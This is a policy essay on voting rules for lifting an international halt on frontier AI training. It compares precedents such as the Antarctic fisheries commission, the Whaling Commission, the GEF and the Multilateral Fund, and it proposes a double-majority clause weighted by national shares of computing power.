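An expiry date is the most direct of several kinds of clause that can keep a ban from outlasting the reasons for it. It favours the states that want to resume the banned activity, but it can also make a ban possible. In 2016 the commission that manages fishing around Antarctica, which decides by consensus, created a large protected area in the Ross Sea. To win over reluctant fishing states, the members agreed that the protection would last 35 years unless they renewed it.

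One of the same commission's rules spread the catch of krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, over four areas so that boats would not concentrate in one. The rule expired in 2024 because members could not agree to extend it, so a state that wanted more freedom to fish had only to withhold its consent. In the following season, boats reached the overall catch limit for the first time and the fishery closed early. Two more weeks of talks ended in November 2026 without agreement on krill or on new protected areas, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026).

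An AI halt could have an expiry date without leaving the decision to the resource holders if a majority of either group were enough to renew it. Each group could then prolong the halt, as it could under an open-ended halt that needs both majorities to lift. But a group would have to vote for renewal every few years and explain why the halt was still necessary, whereas it could keep an open-ended halt in place by staying silent. The halt would lapse if members no longer cared enough to renew it.

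### Thresholds that fall over time

A falling threshold makes a ban easier to lift over time. For example, lifting an AI halt might require the votes of five of seven non-frontier states during the first five years and four after that. This also favours resumption, but less strongly than an expiry date does, because supporters of resumption still have to win a vote.

A threshold that falls over time can discourage compromise shortly before each drop. A resource holder with four supporters in year 4 could offer a fifth state better safeguards in return for its vote, or wait a year and offer nothing. Smaller and more frequent steps would reduce the reward for waiting. The threshold should not fall below a majority, because three of seven states could otherwise consent for a group that mostly refused.

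The original law of the sea convention contained a falling threshold of this kind. Fifteen years after commercial seabed mining began, a conference would review the system. It would seek consensus for five years, after which three-quarters of the member states could adopt changes, and these would bind everyone once three-quarters had ratified them. The Reagan administration objected that this could bind the United States without its consent, and the 1994 agreement removed the clause. The states with mining technology feared the falling threshold because they expected the majority to tighten the rules. Resource holders in an AI halt would probably accept a falling threshold for lifting the halt but not for extending it to smaller models.

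### Partial lifting

Members may find it easier to agree on a limited exception than on ending a ban. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions worked this way, and the Whaling Commission sets quotas for whaling by Indigenous communities, which the moratorium doesn't cover. These quotas expire, so the hunting stops if members deadlock over renewing them.

That gave others something to bargain with. In 2002 Japan and its allies voted down the quota for bowhead whales, which communities in Alaska and the Russian Far East hunt for food. Japan wanted a quota for its own coastal whalers, which the United States had opposed. Members restored the bowhead quota at a special meeting five months later.

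In 2018 the Commission changed the default by adopting a limited form of automatic renewal. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports a vote of 58 to 7, with five abstentions. The measure probably passed so easily because the hunts were small and few members objected to them. Members first used the procedure in 2024, to extend quotas for six years from 2026, according to NOAA's *U.S. sees progress at International Whaling Commission meeting*.

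A broader compromise failed in 2010. The Commission's chairman proposed ten years of limited commercial quotas for Japan, Norway and Iceland, which in return would have accepted lower catches and international supervision. Opponents of whaling feared they would never get the full ban back, and the talks collapsed without a vote.

Temporary permission formally favours the cautious side, because it ends unless members renew it. But renewal can become hard to refuse once companies have invested and customers depend on the product. A state that had used a newly trained model in its hospitals and army for a year would push hard for renewal, and might keep the model even if the vote went against it.

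### An easier vote to bring the ban back

The last option is to require a smaller majority to restore a ban than to lift it. For example, lifting an AI halt might take the agreement of both groups, while one group alone could reimpose it. This protects the cautious side, but it may also help the other side get the halt lifted earlier.

Suppose each non-frontier state expects to gain $1 billion if resumed training is safe and to lose $199 billion if it is not. Each state then breaks even at a 0.5 percent risk of harm. If the right to reimpose the halt would stop the damage early and limit the loss to $49 billion, the break-even risk rises to 2 percent. In the example with yearly estimates, both groups would then be ready to resume in year 4 instead of year 7.

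The UN's sanctions on Iran followed an extreme version of this arrangement. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, a participating state could complain that Iran was breaking its promises, and the suspended sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, a decision any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

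Resource holders would have reason to dislike such a rule, because companies would hesitate to build data centres that one group of states could shut down at the next meeting. A minimum period between lifting and reimposing the halt would reassure them, but it would delay the response to an accident. The calculation also assumes that restoring the halt would limit the damage, but it would not if thieves had already copied a dangerous model.

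## The two rules applied to an AI halt

Computing power is far more concentrated than contributions to the GEF, and published proposals for an AI halt give very few states a vote on ending it.

### Who ends the halt in published proposals

The best-known call for a halt, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, sets two conditions for ending it but names nobody to apply them. The statement, quoted in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's list of signers includes Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. People with such different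 politics would probably not have agreed on a voting rule.

Under MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China alone. The Council acts only by consensus and can amend any article as soon as its members agree. Other parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council does not have to adopt their recommendations. MIRI argues that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that the agreement will be easier to adapt if few parties have to approve a change.

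In effect, this is parity voting with one state in each group. Either the United States or China can keep the halt in force, and together they can lift it even if every other party objects. The Council may admit more members, but each would also have a veto. A single non-frontier state on the Council would therefore have as much power as parity voting gives to a majority of all non-frontier states.

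The draft also allows a halt to be loosened without an amendment. A technical body under the Council can change the limit on the size of a training run, initially 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and can exempt activities that its head considers safe. Either Council member can veto these changes, but no other state can. Finke points out that raising such a limit far enough amounts to ending the agreement.

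One objection to the draft is that it has no exit plan. In the LessWrong discussion of *New report*, a commenter replied that the draft creates a governing body that can change the rules, and doubted that a rival proposal called Plan A had more of an exit plan. This is a fair reply, but it makes membership of the governing body the most important question for any state outside it.

Finke's own proposal, from July 2026, gives more states a say. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not, they might agree to extend the agreement by two years or to terminate it. He doesn't specify what happens if they agree on neither, but the agreement would presumably lapse. In case unanimity proves too hard, he suggests naming a subset of signatories whose agreement would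 be enough.

The campaign group PauseAI wants every UN member to sign a treaty. It also wants an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to grant approvals, which would leave much of the decision to the agency's officials.

The Statement, MIRI's draft and Finke's proposal do not use a double majority. Finke's subset comes closest, because a double majority could define it. He also surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set criteria for ending the whole agreement, so anyone drafting a rule for lifting an AI halt has little precedent to follow.

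### Computing power by country

The latest national estimates are in *Geopolitics of AI*, which the research group Epoch AI released in October 2026. According to these estimates, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States by then and about 10 percent was in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together had about 18 percent. The US share is four times that of the largest donor in the GEF's first four rounds of pledges, which provided 18 percent of the money.

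The American share is growing. The United States accounted for 78 percent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The same report puts China's share at about 18 percent by number of chips, which is higher than its share by performance because China relies more on weaker chips. So the choice of measure alone could nearly double China's weight in a vote.

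Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which are unreliable for counting smuggled chips. It separately estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. If the 10 percent figure excludes all these chips, China's true share is about 14 percent on the middle estimate and 20 percent on the highest, while the American share is still at least 64 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats an older set of Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound.

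Counting known data centres would be even less reliable. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI's July 2026 list of more than 60 sites covered only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power, even though some of the sites were still under construction.

A country's share of AI computing power also depends on whether chips are counted by location, ownership or use. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including chips located abroad, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Location and ownership give almost the same figure for the United States, but not for a Gulf state that hosts foreign-owned data centres.

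Any count also goes out of date quickly. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. A treaty that weights votes by computing power therefore has to specify the date of the count as well as the measure.

### One hundred states

Suppose 100 states have joined an AI halt. State A has 70 percent of their computing power, B has 15 percent, and C, D and E have 5 percent each. The other 95 have none. Lifting the halt requires 60 percent of the states and 60 percent of the computing power, the same thresholds as in the GEF.

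A can block alone, because the other 99 states have only 30 percent of the computing power. Any 41 states can also block through the count of states. B, C, D and E can't block even together, because they are only four states and A's 70 percent is enough to pass the computing test. The second-largest holder of computing power is therefore no more able to block than a state with no chips.

Raising the computing threshold above 85 percent would protect B by giving it a veto, because the others together hold exactly 85 percent. At 86 percent, C, D and E could also block by acting together.

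Suppose the states use the Multilateral Fund's rule instead, with the five resource holders, A to E, as one group and the 95 non-frontier states as the other. If all 100 states vote, lifting the halt requires at least three votes from the first group, 48 from the second and 67 overall.

| States that refuse | 60% of states and 60% of computing power | 60% of states and 86% of computing power | Majority of each group and two-thirds overall |
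|---|---|---|---|
| A | Block | Block | Cannot block |
| B | Cannot block | Block | Cannot block |
| A and B | Block | Block | Cannot block |
| C, D and E | Cannot block | Block | Block |
| 34 non-frontier states | Cannot block | Cannot block | Block |
| 41 non-frontier states | Block | Block | Block |

Under the fund's rule, C, D and E could lift the halt with 64 non-frontier states, even if A and B, which hold 85 percent of the computing power, both objected. C, D and E could also keep the halt in force when the other 97 states wanted to lift it. The two-thirds requirement protects non-frontier states much more than the requirement for a majority within their group does. If everyone votes, a motion backed by all five resource holders still needs 62 non-frontier votes to reach two-thirds, so the group requirement of 48 never affects the result.

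The GEF's rule is more lopsided with the real shares than in the example. The United States has 72 percent of the computing power, so it passes the computing test by itself, and the other states can't pass it without the United States. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined, the United States could lift the halt with the votes of any 115 others, while China could block this only together with 77 other states. China would have a veto of its own only if the computing threshold were above 90 percent, or above 82 percent if the treaty counted chips instead of performance.

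China would have little reason to accept a halt under the Global Environment Facility's rule. Nor would the United States have much reason to accept the Multilateral Fund's rule, which would give it no more say than the smallest resource holder. A halt that needs both countries therefore could not use either fund's rule unchanged.

### A hybrid and its premises

A hybrid could combine the Multilateral Fund's separate voting groups with the GEF's extra weight for large holders. Lifting the halt would require a majority of the resource holders, including every state with more than 5 percent of the computing power, and 60 percent of the non-frontier states. In the 100-state example, A or B could block the lifting alone, C, D and E could block it together, and so could any 39 non-frontier states.

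The argument that this gives each side a real check has five premises:

1. The members of each side share an interest in when the halt ends.
2. The groups in the rule match the sides in the dispute.
3. Blocking a motion keeps the halt in force.
4. States that lose the vote comply with the result.
5. A deadlock costs less than a wrong decision to lift the halt.

### Interests within each side

Non-frontier states may disagree with one another about the first premise because many want AI's benefits soon. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, although the United States and China control most of the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). The government of a country with too few doctors might care more about a better medical model than about a small risk of catastrophe, especially if it thinks that risk will exist whatever it does.

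But states could want AI's benefits without wanting to lift the halt. MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use, allow small training runs and permit exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Resource holders could meet much of the demand by sharing their existing systems, but this would not replace the gains from more capable models. Finke assumes governments would expect such models to raise economic growth substantially for years. Non-frontier states are more likely to unite against a partial lifting that lets only the present leaders train.

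Resource holders have less in common. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and each country would worry more about the other's advantage than about a vote by states without chips. The hybrid doesn't depend on their agreeing, because each has its own veto.

The case is harder when both sides want to end the halt. If A, B and E want to resume for commercial reasons, and 57 non-frontier states want cheaper and better AI, the halt ends at the first vote, and the other 38 non-frontier states can't stop it. Requiring two majorities protects each side from the other, but not from a mistake they both make. Preventing such a mistake requires something besides a vote, such as a technical finding that training is safe.

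### Cautious states in both groups

Even if the rules of an AI halt settle the hard cases of membership, the two groups may not match the two sides of the disagreement, because each group may contain both cautious and eager states. Suppose C, D and 38 non-frontier states vote to keep the halt. The other three of the five resource holders, including A and B, vote to end it, as do the other 57 of the 95 non-frontier states. The halt ends, although 40 of the 100 states voted to keep it.

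The Multilateral Fund's overall two-thirds test would prevent this, because any 34 states could block. But if the hybrid included that test, 34 non-frontier states could also block by themselves, and the 60 percent requirement would no longer matter. The test would make deadlock more likely in order to protect a minority that could not persuade 39 non-frontier states.

Leaving the test out seems better, because the groups do not have to match every possible disagreement. They only have to keep the halt from ending against the wishes of a state large enough to wreck it, or of a large share of the states that cannot defend themselves any other way. The hybrid does both, although it will sometimes disappoint a coalition of smaller resource holders and cautious non-frontier states.

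### What a blocked motion leaves in place

The third premise depends on the text of the agreement. Blocking would preserve a halt with no expiry date, such as the one in MIRI's draft, but not one with an expiry date, such as Finke's.

A veto over lifting is useful even to a resource holder that wants to resume, because it can stop a rival from resuming first. The United States would want to block an exemption that let only Chinese companies train, and China would want to block the reverse. But the veto can't make the halt end, which is a good objection to the claim that both sides gain equally.

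A halt can also weaken while the states argue, even if nobody lifts it. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. If that continued for a little over four years, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take only 10<sup>22</sup>, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring. The draft bans much of the relevant research for this reason, but some of that research would be hard to detect.

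Its technical body can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either the United States or China could block that approval. States that rely on a veto over lifting the halt therefore also need an easy way to tighten it, because deadlock otherwise slowly favours the side that wants to resume.

### Whether the losers comply

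The fourth premise is the weakest. Suppose A and B both want to resume and 39 non-frontier states block the motion. The losing side would have 85 percent of the computing power and the blocking states none. Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless the parties can physically stop one another's chips. He adds that a good reputation is worth most if states with and without advanced AI keep trading, which is uncertain.

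Rules on leaving might slow a resource holder down. MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to remove or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack its facilities. This might deter a middle power, but few governments would threaten to bomb data centres in the United States or China, the two countries the draft relies on to lead enforcement.

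Finke would require only four months' notice, because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre and he wants signatories to be able to stay ahead of a non-member that starts building one. But a resource holder that leaves already has its chips, so it doesn't need to build anything.

Non-frontier states have some leverage. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, as 何 reports, and AI companies want customers in other countries. An embargo on new chips could hurt a resource holder badly within a few years, because new capacity is growing so fast, but it would not stop a training run on chips already installed.

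Hardware could give the veto more force. MIRI mentions, but leaves out of its draft, switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips, and locks that would disable a chip unless several parties kept renewing its licence. If non-frontier states held one of the keys to such a lock, they could disable the chips by refusing to renew the licence. Resource holders would accept this only if they greatly feared the danger, and the parties could not add it to a treaty after a dispute had begun.

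Without such a lock, the non-frontier veto works best when at least one large resource holder also wants the halt to continue. It is least reliable when the United States and China agree to resume, which is when non-frontier states would need it most. Even then, the veto would stop the two countries from lifting the halt lawfully, as they could under MIRI's draft. They would have to break the agreement openly, which some governments would hesitate to do.

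### The cost of waiting

The case for the fifth premise is that states can correct an unnecessary delay but perhaps not a catastrophe. Suppose a year's delay would mean losing benefits worth 2 percent of the world's annual output, and a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 20 years of output. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points.

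That calculation assumes nothing dangerous happens during the year. If there is also a 0.5 percent chance that a secret project or a non-member causes the same catastrophe while the members wait, and resuming would remove that chance, then waiting has to lower the risk from the members' own training by more than 0.6 percentage points. MIRI acknowledges that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building the technology themselves.

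So the fifth premise is probably true early in a well-monitored halt, when researchers are still learning how to make training safer and few outsiders have enough chips to catch up. It becomes less certain as safety research slows or monitoring gets worse. A deadlock also hurts some states more than others. A resource holder with idle data centres loses money every month, while a state that wants a payment or a trade concession for its vote may gain by waiting.

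### A model clause

The following clause would put the hybrid into a halt of unlimited duration.

> The parties may end the halt, or permit any training that it forbids, only if a majority of the resource holders, including every major holder, and at least 60 percent of the non-frontier states vote in favor. A party that abstains or does not vote counts as voting against. Any party may vote in writing. When the halt begins and every January after that, inspectors shall publish each party's share of the AI computing power on the parties' territory, measured by performance. A party with at least 1 percent is a resource holder for motions introduced before the next count. A party that has exceeded 5 percent at any count is a major holder and remains a resource holder. A party may introduce a motion only within six months after a technical panel finds, by a two-thirds vote of its members, that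 developers have met the safety conditions in the annex. Each group shall appoint half of the panel for fixed terms. The parties shall vote between 60 and 120 days after a motion is introduced, and if it fails, the halt continues.

The first sentence covers exemptions and higher limits as well as ending the halt completely, because otherwise a technical body could lift the halt one step at a time. It does not cover decisions to tighten the halt, which should be easier to make.

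A veto for each state above 5 percent protects China more reliably than a single computing threshold. A threshold of 90 percent would leave China's veto in doubt, since its share of computing power is only about 10 percent. A threshold of 95 percent would secure the veto, but would also let several small resource holders block by pooling their shares. Under the 5 percent clause, China has a veto whether or not inspectors find the smuggled chips. At most three other states could have a veto at the start, because the rest of the world has only about 18 percent of the computing power.

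The clause requires approval from 60 percent of non-frontier states instead of a bare majority so that resource holders have to win over more of them, by persuasion or payment. A higher threshold would let a small minority hold out for concessions.

Abstentions count as votes against, as in the GEF. Under the Multilateral Fund's method, a few states could lift the halt on behalf of a group whose members mostly did not vote. The drawback of the GEF's method is that small states often miss meetings, which makes the threshold harder to reach. If the 95 non-frontier states attended at the same rate as the ozone treaty's parties did in July 2026, about 72 would be present, and supporters would need votes from 57 of them, or 79 percent. Allowing states to vote in writing should reduce this problem.

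The line between the groups has to be far above the limit on training. By MIRI's figures, 1,600 H100 chips could carry out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a week and would have cost about $50 million in 2025. Dozens of governments could afford that, so a test based on the ability to break the halt would put many ordinary states among the resource holders. By the figures Liang reports, one percent of the world's AI computing power is more than 400,000 H100s. This is over twice the average size of the data centres on Epoch AI's list and probably enough to train a frontier model.

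Major holders keep their status because the United States could otherwise use export controls to take away China's veto. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. China's share could therefore fall below 5 percent during a long halt. Permanent status also lets a major holder dismantle chips without losing its veto. A state whose share later rises above 5 percent would also gain a veto, but it would need about two million H100s.

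The parties can negotiate for up to 120 days and then have to vote, which prevents disputes over whether they have tried hard enough to reach consensus. If the motion fails, its supporters can try again while the panel's finding is less than six months old. After that they need a new finding, so neither side has to rely on old evidence.

The technical finding allows a vote but does not end the halt or lower the majorities required. Finke explains that governments would resist giving experts more power than this because a council that estimated the overall chance of catastrophe might weigh the dangers differently from the governments, or be more or less cautious. He suggests asking experts narrower questions instead, and the annex would contain such questions.

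Narrow tests can mislead, however. In one case Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments should therefore be free to vote no even after a favourable finding.

The panel is also the clause's only protection if both groups are eager to resume. On a panel of twelve, a finding would need eight votes, including at least two from each group's appointees, and any five members could block it. If all the governments were impatient to resume, they could still appoint experts who were too. Fixed terms would delay this by keeping earlier appointees in place, whereas the Council in MIRI's draft can recall the head of its technical body at any time.
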